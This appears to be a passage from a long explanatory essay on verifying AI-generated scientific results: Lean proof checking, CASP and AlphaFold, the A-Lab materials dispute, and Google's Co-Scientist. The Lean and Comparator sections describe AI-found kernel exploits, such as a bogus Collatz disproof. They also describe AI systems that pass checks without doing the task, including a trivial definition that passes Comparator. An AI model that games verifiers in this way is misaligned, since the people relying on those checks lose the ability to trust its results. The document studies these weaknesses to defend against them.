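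*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to parameters that the kernel failed to check. In Lean, people define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it, and such a definition can have parameters. When one definition appeared inside another in a particular way, the kernel dropped any parameter that the definition never used, without first checking that it made sense. Someone could therefore hide an invalid expression there and get the kernel to accept a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the claim that the Collatz conjecture is false.

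Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the code checks the parameters before passing a definition to the kernel. The proof used metaprogramming, running a program that built the definition and passed it directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later.

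Nanoda did check the parameters, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The proof contained an expression that the kernel did not check and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find such a bug.

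This case matters for any arrangement that relies on several independent checks. Two programs by different people are unlikely to make the same mistake on an honest proof. But an AI system that tries one proof after another until a checker accepts it is selecting for acceptance, so it may find the rare proof that gets past both checkers. Another checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its author had carried over this part of the official kernel, including the bug.

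Lawrence Paulson thinks extra checkers have been oversold. Lean stores each complete proof, and de Moura had argued in March, in *Who Watches the Provers?*, that this lets anyone recheck the proof independently. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through, and that nanoda had missed this one too. He thinks stored proofs use a great deal of memory for little benefit. Some proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he helped build, do not need them because the programming language stops other parts of the software from creating a theorem except through the kernel.

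De Moura drew a different conclusion from the same case, since fooling both checkers took two separate bugs and users with an up-to-date nanoda should have been safe. He also reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught every one Selsam found. This is some evidence against Paulson, but because Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, it does not contradict Paulson's point that no independent checker had caught a false theorem that mathematicians already believed.

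The same kind of search led Lean's developers to fix several more bugs. A week before Gopinathan's report, the Lean (2026) release notes credited Patrick Hulin with finding a different kernel bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean notes for 14 September list three more found through AI-driven attacks on the kernel. A public test site, Lean Kernel Arena, now runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept. The developers added the Collatz trick to its tests.

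*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean has come with four additional kernels since October. One command checks a project with all of them. Two of the kernels are nanoda and lean4lean. Claude wrote the third, con-leche, under close supervision by Breitner, and also wrote a proof that con-leche is consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code, but not in Lean's compiler. Because a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler as well, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which produced the fourth kernel, con-ron. Breitner used a tool for verifying Rust programs to show that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm as con-leche.

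This is somewhat circular because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If that kernel has an undiscovered bug, the proof could in principle depend on it. That would matter only if con-leche were also flawed and the AI-written proof happened to exploit the bug in a way that hid the flaw. De Moura does not call the new kernels bulletproof, and he asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree.

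These tools were available in time to check Alpöge's proof. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean also accepted all the files, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of calculation steps.

### Comparator

AI systems sometimes find ways to pass a check without doing the task that people set. A checker for AI-written proofs therefore has to assume that the code might be dishonest, even if nobody meant it to be. The Lean FRO wrote a tool for this, which it developed with feedback from the organisers of a mathematics competition for AI systems. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes a procedure that starts with two files. The person who wants a proof writes a "challenge" file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Whoever claims to have a proof writes a "solution" file with the same theorem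 and the proof filled in. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, so that the solution cannot tamper with the challenge.
2. It checks that the theorem in the solution is the same as the one in the challenge, along with every definition that the theorem uses.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the challenger allowed.
4. It runs the whole solution through the kernel again.

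This means nobody has to read the solution, however long it is, if the challenge is right. Someone still has to write or read the challenge, including any definitions outside Mathlib, and be satisfied that it expresses the intended theorem. People also have to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the kernel. The kernel was the weak point in July, when the Collatz bug got past even Comparator, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July. Hulin's bug did not get past Comparator, because it worked only if the dishonest program ran alongside the kernel. The public version of Comparator now also runs nanoda by default.

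Comparator is also weaker when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, as it might for an open question. For example, a challenge might require a statement S and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when S is. The challenger expects the solver to choose "true" or "false" for S, but the solver can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. This solution passes every automatic check without settling whether the hypothesis is true. According to the documentation, such solutions always need an additional verifier, possibly a person.

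### Certified results that nobody understands

At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised AI companies for publishing papers that people can hardly follow and for keeping other results secret. They said this risks needless errors and an illusion of progress. Buzzard told the meeting that the companies are doing only one part of the job. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he will not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

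Tymoczko raised a similar worry in 1979, when he compared the computer in the four-colour proof to a Martian whose word mathematicians trust. De Moura thinks questions about bugs in Lean are fair, since many mathematicians had never heard of it. He answers that the Navier–Stokes proof has also passed checkers written by other people. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about authority, because anyone with the files and enough computing power can rerun a Lean check instead of taking someone's word for the result. De Moura thinks the remaining distrust is mostly ethical, over matters such as how AI companies obtain their data.

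But his reply is about whether the results are true, and many mathematicians also want to know why they are true. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would confirm the many theorems that mathematicians have proved by assuming it, even if nobody understood the proof. Other benefits depend on understanding. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics.

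Nobody has yet given such an explanation, and Alpöge does not claim to have one. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

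## Protein structure prediction and its blind tests

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but measuring it can take months or years. By 2021 researchers had measured the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins but knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. For half a century, computational biologists have tried to predict the shape from the sequence alone.

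A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, but researchers check a predicted protein structure only by comparing it with a measured one, whatever method produced it. The comparison is fair only if the predictor has not seen the measurement. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run such blind tests every two years since 1994.

### How CASP works

Each round of CASP is a blind test, meaning that the organisers keep the answers from the people they are testing. It has five steps:

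1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just measured or are about to measure, and keep the data private.
2. The organisers publish the amino-acid sequences, which they call targets.
3. Research groups submit predicted structures, typically within three weeks.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures.
5. The organisers release the predictions and scores, and the assessors publish their analysis in a journal.

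CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026), the organisers' page for the latest round, bars assessors from competing in the part they judge. Participants may not contact the assessors directly, and nobody may speak at the conference without first describing their method.

The 2024 round, CASP16, had 101 targets from 56 laboratories. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions. The targets are deliberately difficult. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a randomly chosen, recently measured structure would on average be easier to predict than most of them.

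The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. Software lays the prediction over the measured structure and checks how far each amino acid is from where it should be, using one central carbon atom to mark its position. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 83.75. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, regards a score of around 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

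### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first entered CASP in 2018 and won with its program AlphaFold, which had a median score of 59 on the hardest targets. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2, a completely redesigned network, which had a median score of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 overall.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that, in half of the cases, the backbone of the predicted protein was within 0.96 ångströms (Å) of the measured one, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. In its press release, CASP described the challenge as finding the shape of any protein and said that AlphaFold could determine the shape of many.

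AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and related sequences from other organisms. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so comparing the sequences gives clues about which parts are close together. The network turns these clues into atom positions. Its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

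DeepMind had trained the network on structures published by the end of April 2018, so the training data could not have included the answers for 2020. The result was good enough that the organisers still worried about cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave DeepMind a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for about ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so nobody could have leaked it. With AlphaFold's prediction, his group could finally make sense of its X-ray data.

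Jumper and colleagues also studied how the network reaches its predictions. They trained a separate output stage for each of its 48 main blocks to see what structure the network would have predicted at that point. For one protein the final shape appeared within a few layers, while for a coronavirus protein the network kept rearranging pieces through many layers. This is interpretability research, but the CASP assessors did not need it to score the predictions.

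### The rounds since then

In 2022, groups building on AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of complexes, in which several proteins fit together. Progress then slowed, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no improvement for single proteins in 2024, probably because the best predictions already match the measurements to within experimental error. Comparing predictions with measurements can now also reveal errors in the experiments. For three of the 2024 targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structures.

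Other categories went less well in 2024:

- **Complexes:** More than 30% of the targets were very hard, especially antibodies bound to their targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group got only about a quarter of these right.
- **RNA:** Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that few RNA structures exist to train on.
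- **Drug-like molecules:** AlphaFold 3, a newer version, placed about half of them accurately enough to be useful to a chemist. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were very unsuccessful, and giving participants the measured structures did not help.

The organisers aimed the 2026 round, CASP17, at these weak areas. The first results came out at the end of November. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. Xinhua's source was the supercomputer centre, and the article gives rankings but no scores, so it is unclear whether anyone has become much better at the hard cases.

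### The confidence score

CASP can test predictions only for proteins whose structures somebody is measuring. For other proteins, users rely on pLDDT, a score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold attaches to its own predictions. The name stands for "predicted local distance difference test". The local distance difference test (lDDT) scores a prediction against a measured structure by comparing the distances from each amino acid to its neighbours in the two structures. Measured structures were available during training, so the network could learn to predict its lDDT as well as the structure.

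A score like this is well calibrated if it is right on average. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 10,795 protein chains whose structures had come out after the training cut-off. The line that best fitted the results was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 therefore had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so an individual chain's true score could be well above or below that average. DeepMind's researchers ran this test themselves on public structures, which makes it weaker evidence than a CASP result. But CASP has since found that predictors' own accuracy estimates are consistently reliable for single proteins.

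Researchers call a pLDDT above 90 very high confidence, and many rely on the score when deciding how to use a prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) covers 98.5% of human proteins, but only 36% of the amino acids in those predictions score above 90, and 42% score below 70. Many of the low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape. Crystallographers often start from an AlphaFold prediction when working out a structure from X-ray data, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes how their software converts pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position. A public database holds predictions for about 200 million proteins. In 2026 its maintainers added almost two million high-confidence predicted complexes, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

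Independent methods have not replaced AlphaFold 2's own score for judging its predictions. In 2024 CASP gave participants about 8,000 predictions for each target and asked them to pick the most accurate. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the prediction chosen by AlphaFold 2's score was typically about 0.02 worse than the best one available, while those chosen by the best independent methods were about 0.05 worse. So when a protein's structure has not been measured, the most reliable warning that a prediction may be wrong comes from the network that made it, not from an independent check.

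A confidence score that is calibrated for one kind of question may also be poorly calibrated for another. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, had to adjust AlphaFold's scores for the contact surfaces between proteins before the scores could be read as probabilities that a predicted surface is good enough. General-purpose AI agents may have no useful confidence score. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on structure prediction. According to an AI-written summary on the paper's web page, the agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

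### Comparing predictions with new experiments

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with X-ray data on 102 proteins from 2021 and 2022. Crystallographers use such data to map where a crystal's electrons are, then fit a model of the atoms into the map. The team calculated the maps without using the original experimenters' published models, so the maps could not be biased towards those models. They started from AlphaFold predictions instead, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

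The published models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions. The team then measured how far each predicted amino acid was from its position in the published model. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures of the same protein, crystallised in two different ways.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
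|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Higher confidence scores went with smaller errors. But even in the top band, one amino acid in ten was more than 2 Å out, and the score could not show which ones. An error of 1 Å hardly matters to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead someone working out how a drug fits into a protein.

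Part of the explanation is that pLDDT measures whether an amino acid is in the right place relative to its neighbours. A prediction can get each neighbourhood nearly right and still have whole sections slightly bent or shifted. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for this distortion, the median difference between the predictions and the published models fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å.

Some errors were local and affected side chains, which are the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemical work. Of the side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% were positioned differently from the published model, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. Errors were as common among the amino acids biologists cared about. Of the 733 that the original papers discussed by name, 53 (7%) had side chains that clearly contradicted the data.

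These figures come from a fairly small sample that was easier than usual for AlphaFold, since 86% of the amino acids had a pLDDT above 90. Terwilliger and colleagues nevertheless found the predictions "astonishingly accurate" in many cases. They recommend treating them as hypotheses and measuring the structure when the details matter.

AlphaFold 2 does not account for drugs, metal ions, chemical modifications or the conditions around the protein. Jumper and colleagues describe it as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. It can therefore predict the shape of a zinc-binding site correctly without representing the zinc, because proteins with that sequence usually appear with zinc in the archive. It does not show how the protein chain folds into its final shape, and a correct shape does not by itself establish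 what the protein does in a cell.

### When there is no answer to hold back

People fixed AlphaFold's hypothesis space, in which every answer is a set of atomic positions for a given sequence. The network proposes a structure, and a laboratory that did not use the network checks it. Nobody needs to understand the network's 48 blocks as long as the laboratory's mistakes are unlikely to match the network's. That condition is becoming harder to meet because crystallographers now often start from AlphaFold's predictions. The X-ray data can still contradict a prediction, as they did in many of Terwilliger's comparisons.

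John Jumper of Google DeepMind, one of the companies CASP tests, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. The main protection against favouritism is that DeepMind does not supply the answers, and anyone can recalculate the scores once the structures are public. CASP also depends on outside money. By July 2025 its funding from the US National Institutes of Health had run out, and emergency support from the University of California, Davis, was due to end that August, according to a press report quoted by a forum user, boboviz (2025).

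Blind tests are weaker for proteins with more than one shape. A laboratory may have measured only some of the shapes, so a prediction that looks wrong could match one that nobody has observed yet. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite this as one reason such predictions were hard to assess in 2024. Only one of the ten targets with several distinct shapes had high-accuracy predictions of a previously unknown shape.

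Two targets in that round had no measured structure to compare predictions with. Both were versions of a flexible link, six amino acids long, between two parts of a bacterial protein. The organisers had two kinds of indirect measurement and asked entrants for up to 1,000 shapes, with the share of time the link spends in each. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both measurements, and those that fitted one best did not rank highly on the other. The assessors had to decide how much weight to give each measurement, which they do not have to do when a laboratory supplies a structure.

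For most of the 200 million predictions in the database, no measurement exists and nobody plans to make one. Users have only the confidence score and the evidence that the score worked on other proteins. Interpretability researchers are usually in a similar position, because no laboratory can measure the correct explanation of a network and keep it secret for a blind test. Some researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a network so that they have an answer to hide.

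## A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It makes inorganic compounds, such as metal oxides and phosphates, by mixing and heating powders, and uses software to assess from X-ray measurements whether each attempt worked. The same system therefore makes the compounds and evaluates the results, whereas in CASP the measured structures come from laboratories that had no part in the predictions.

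*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. Gerbrand Ceder and Yan Zeng led the team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that the X-ray data did not support this claim. In January 2026 the team corrected the paper, which now claims 36 compounds out of 57 and no longer has the word "novel" in its title.

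### How A-Lab works

People chose the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of compounds with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. They looked for compounds that were calculated to be stable, or very nearly so, and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of measured crystal structures. According to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they then dropped compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements and compositions that appeared in a collection of published recipes, which left 432. Of these, 146 should survive contact with air, and the team picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

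Software then proposed up to five recipes for each target, using 33,343 recipes extracted from the scientific literature. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, the first recipe used the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. For the second, the software found the most similar compound in its collection, BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, and used its ingredients, with nickel oxide in place of barium carbonate. Another model suggested the furnace temperature.

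Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the measurement gives a pattern of peaks. A neural network compared this pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements, and listed the compounds the powder seemed to contain. A second program checked the list by Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern such a mixture should produce and adjusted details, such as the atomic spacing and the share of each compound, until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

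If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab stopped. Otherwise it tried other ingredients. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes all produced the same two phosphates at 800 °C, which had very little energy left to release by reacting further, so the software looked for ingredients that would not form them. One set formed a different intermediate compound with almost ten times as much energy left to release, and at 1,000 °C it produced a powder that was 75% target. Only six of the 36 successes needed this second stage, and the rest came from the recipes based on the literature.

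Some of the failures also exposed mistakes in the database that had supplied the targets. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a familiar compound that the calculations wrongly rate as highly unstable. Szymanski and colleagues traced three of the 17 failures to probable errors of this kind.

### Compositional disorder

Palgrave joined Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, to reanalyse the results. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. The most common problem was compositional disorder, in which the positions of atoms in a crystal follow a regular pattern but the element at each position can be random.

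In the structure that the Materials Project predicted for Mg₃NiO₄, each nickel atom has a fixed place. In the disordered version, every metal position has a 75% chance of holding magnesium and a 25% chance of holding nickel. Chemists have known for years that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix randomly like this, in any proportion.

Two features of the X-ray data show which version the team had made. The ordered crystal should produce extra peaks, including one near 21.1°, and the measured pattern does not have them. The second clue is the width of the crystal's repeating unit, which is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide. In a random mixture it changes roughly in proportion to the nickel content, x:

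a = 4.214(1 − x) + 4.172x

The team's structure file gives a = 4.203 Å, so x is about 0.26, close to the 0.25 of a random mixture with the composition Mg₃NiO₄. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the powder belonged to the known series of mixtures.

Leeman and colleagues argue that atomic order matters even when the composition is right, because it can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions. Also, if a predicted compound differs from a known one only in being ordered, it counts as new only if somebody shows that its atoms are ordered.

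### What the critics rejected

The critics examined 43 compounds. This included 36 that the original paper had classed as full successes, two of them made only after people had reground or reheated the powder. (These are not the same 36 as in the corrected paper.) In the other seven, the target was less than half of the powder. They found problems with 35 of the 36, often more than one:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
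|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the team had made three of the 58 targets as predicted. One of the three was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 43 whose data they found convincing. But other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

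The reanalysis has limits. The critics did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs, which they admitted gave poorer data. They did not refit all 43 patterns because they thought it was up to the A-Lab team to prove its claims. For many compounds, they showed only that a known material explains the data as well as the predicted one does, which leaves open whether some of the predicted order was there. They also thought other recipes might produce some of the ordered compounds.

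An outside chemist, Susan Latturner of Florida State University, agreed with the main criticism. She told Chemistry World (2024) that many of A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns because they were variants of the same compound. She said the AI had mistaken each new composition for a new compound. She still thought A-Lab's approach deserved publication in a leading journal.

### Measurement, automated reading and database

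A-Lab's check failed in the measurement, the software that interpreted it, and the database used to decide which materials were new. The database caused the most common error.

For some compounds, A-Lab's X-ray measurements could not have shown whether the structure was ordered or disordered. Ordered and disordered MgTi₂NiO₆ have peaks at the same angles, and the heights differ only slightly. The two versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ are also nearly impossible to tell apart, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would add a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Telling such versions apart would take very careful measurements of peak heights, or another method such as neutron scattering.

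For other compounds, the measurement contained the answer and the reading missed it. The predicted form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ should have a very strong peak at 17.9°, and the measured pattern does not. Rietveld programs usually measure the mismatch between the two patterns with a single number:

R = √( Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² )

Here yᵢ is the measured intensity at angle i, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to more precise measurements. Leeman and colleagues point out that a missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can raise such a score by the same amount. The wrong shape may be harmless, but the missing peak can show that the whole structure is wrong.

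A-Lab's fitting program learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering R. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two familiar powders. This test shows whether the program can measure the proportions of compounds known to be present, but not whether it can tell a new compound from a similar known one.

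A good fit to the target is also weak evidence that the target was made unless known materials fit worse. The published fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained, but Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks with two of the starting ingredients and two known compounds.

The closed loop made false successes harder to notice. A-Lab tried another recipe whenever its software decided, rightly or wrongly, that one had failed, and stopped when the software decided that one had worked. A false success therefore ended the search, and each extra recipe was another chance for one to occur.

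People also made part of this mistake. When the automatic fit was poor, members of the team analysed the pattern by hand. If they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted the result as a success. According to Leeman and colleagues, the disordered version was already in the ICSD in most of these cases.

The database problem began before A-Lab's experiments. The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, because standard quantum calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. A known disordered material can therefore appear there as an ordered compound that nobody has made. Searching the ICSD does not reliably catch this, because the ICSD is incomplete. For example, it does not list a disordered MgCuP₂O₇ that chemists described in 1990. New results also take time to enter the ICSD, and DeepMind worked from a 2021 copy.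 Chemists have since made compounds that DeepMind's researchers predicted from that copy, which the researchers reasonably count in their favour. But even a perfect reading of the X-ray pattern for CaFe₂P₂O₉ could not have shown that somebody else had already made it.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also posted further data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* described as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients. This does not settle whether A-Lab made the target compounds, because a mixture of known compounds can contain the same elements in the same overall proportions as the target.

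*Nature* published *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In it, the team writes that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had originally written that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. They now write that earlier reports exist of the same or closely related compositions for many of them. The team also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the software's training data by mistake.

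The team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and judged that the software had been right about 36 of the remaining 40 successes and that the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this work after publication. Leeman and colleagues had accepted only three compounds. Much of the gap arises because the corrected paper explicitly counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics do not.

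The definition explains only part of the disagreement. Leeman and colleagues rejected eight compounds because the fits were too poor, without relying on a known disordered version. The A-Lab team set aside only four as inconclusive, so the two sides still disagree about the X-ray evidence for at least four compounds. That team also did the new check itself, using the same X-ray data, whereas Adam's team had tested the lysine genes with a different kind of experiment.

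The correction changed the team's claims, but the corrected paper still presents improvements to the laboratory as future work. The team wants to improve how the software handles impurities and to add measurements such as electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a new material say how it is new, measure its composition and test whether a known material explains the data. They also want predictions to take disorder into account.

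The same problem has since come up outside A-Lab. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that proposes new materials, suggested the compound TaCr₂O₆, and researchers made a disordered form of it. A later crystallographic analysis found that the disordered form was a material first described in 1971, which was in MatterGen's training data.

Latturner thinks that, for now, a knowledgeable person has to read the data and compare it with the databases and the literature. Berkeley Lab said in *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) that A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. But Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample.

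## Language-model research agents in biology

A-Lab's software worked out how to make compounds that people had already picked from a database. Agents built on large language models can propose ideas on almost any question in biology, because the models have learned from an enormous amount of scientific text. But when an agent proposes something correct, it is hard to tell whether it worked the idea out or repeated it from its training text or a paper it looked up. A laboratory test cannot settle this, because a recalled idea passes as easily as a new one.

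### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that Google built on its language model Gemini. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returns ranked hypotheses with suggested experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe six kinds of agent, which a supervising agent runs in parallel:

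- **Generation** searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- **Reflection** reviews each draft for correctness, quality and novelty.
- **Proximity** groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
- **Ranking** runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, again through simulated debates.
- **Evolution** rewrites the best hypotheses, for instance by combining or simplifying them.
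- **Meta-review** looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and passes them on to the other agents.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the usual version, the chance that a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. After each match the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise.

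Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. But the ratings come from matches between hypotheses that a language model decides, so a high rating only means that the model usually picked that hypothesis over others. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is not independent evidence of quality. They also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 goals, without knowing which system had produced what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, with 1 the best possible. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so this is weak evidence that Co-Scientist's output was better.

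### Co-Scientist's proposals for leukaemia and liver disease

The stronger evidence comes from the laboratory. Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist which of 2,300 approved drugs might also work against any of 34 types of cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in dishes.

The most potent was binimetinib, which halved the survival of some leukaemia cells at 2 nanomolar, a very low concentration. Doctors had already tried it on leukaemia patients in a clinical trial, with limited success, so the idea was hardly new. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment, but experiments on cells in a dish cannot test whether that would work.

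The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again picked from the list, and one of their three choices, KIRA6, worked. Its effect varied widely between cell lines:

| Cell line | KIRA6 needed to halve survival (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

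Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6. But KIRA6 harmed the TK6 cells, which were included to test whether a drug spares other cells, at lower doses than it took to harm two of the four leukaemia lines. Co-Scientist rated its proposal as moderately novel because other researchers had studied KIRA6's target in this leukaemia but had not used KIRA6.

The system also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs worked better together than separately for five combinations in one cell line and three in another, but for only two in both. As with the drug pairs that King's group got from GPT-4, nobody tested combinations that experts had chosen, so the success rate is hard to judge.

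For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's proposed targets, all proteins that affect which genes a cell uses. Drugs against two of them, including the approved cancer treatment vorinostat, reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. In all of these experiments, people set the goal and discarded most of the proposals before testing, so the results measure the system and the experts together.

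### The phage-tail hypothesis and the paper from 2023

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), which can spread antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds a protein shell around itself but needs a tail to get into the next bacterium. It takes the tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A given tail works on only some kinds of bacteria, so the presence of cf-PICIs in many species was puzzling.

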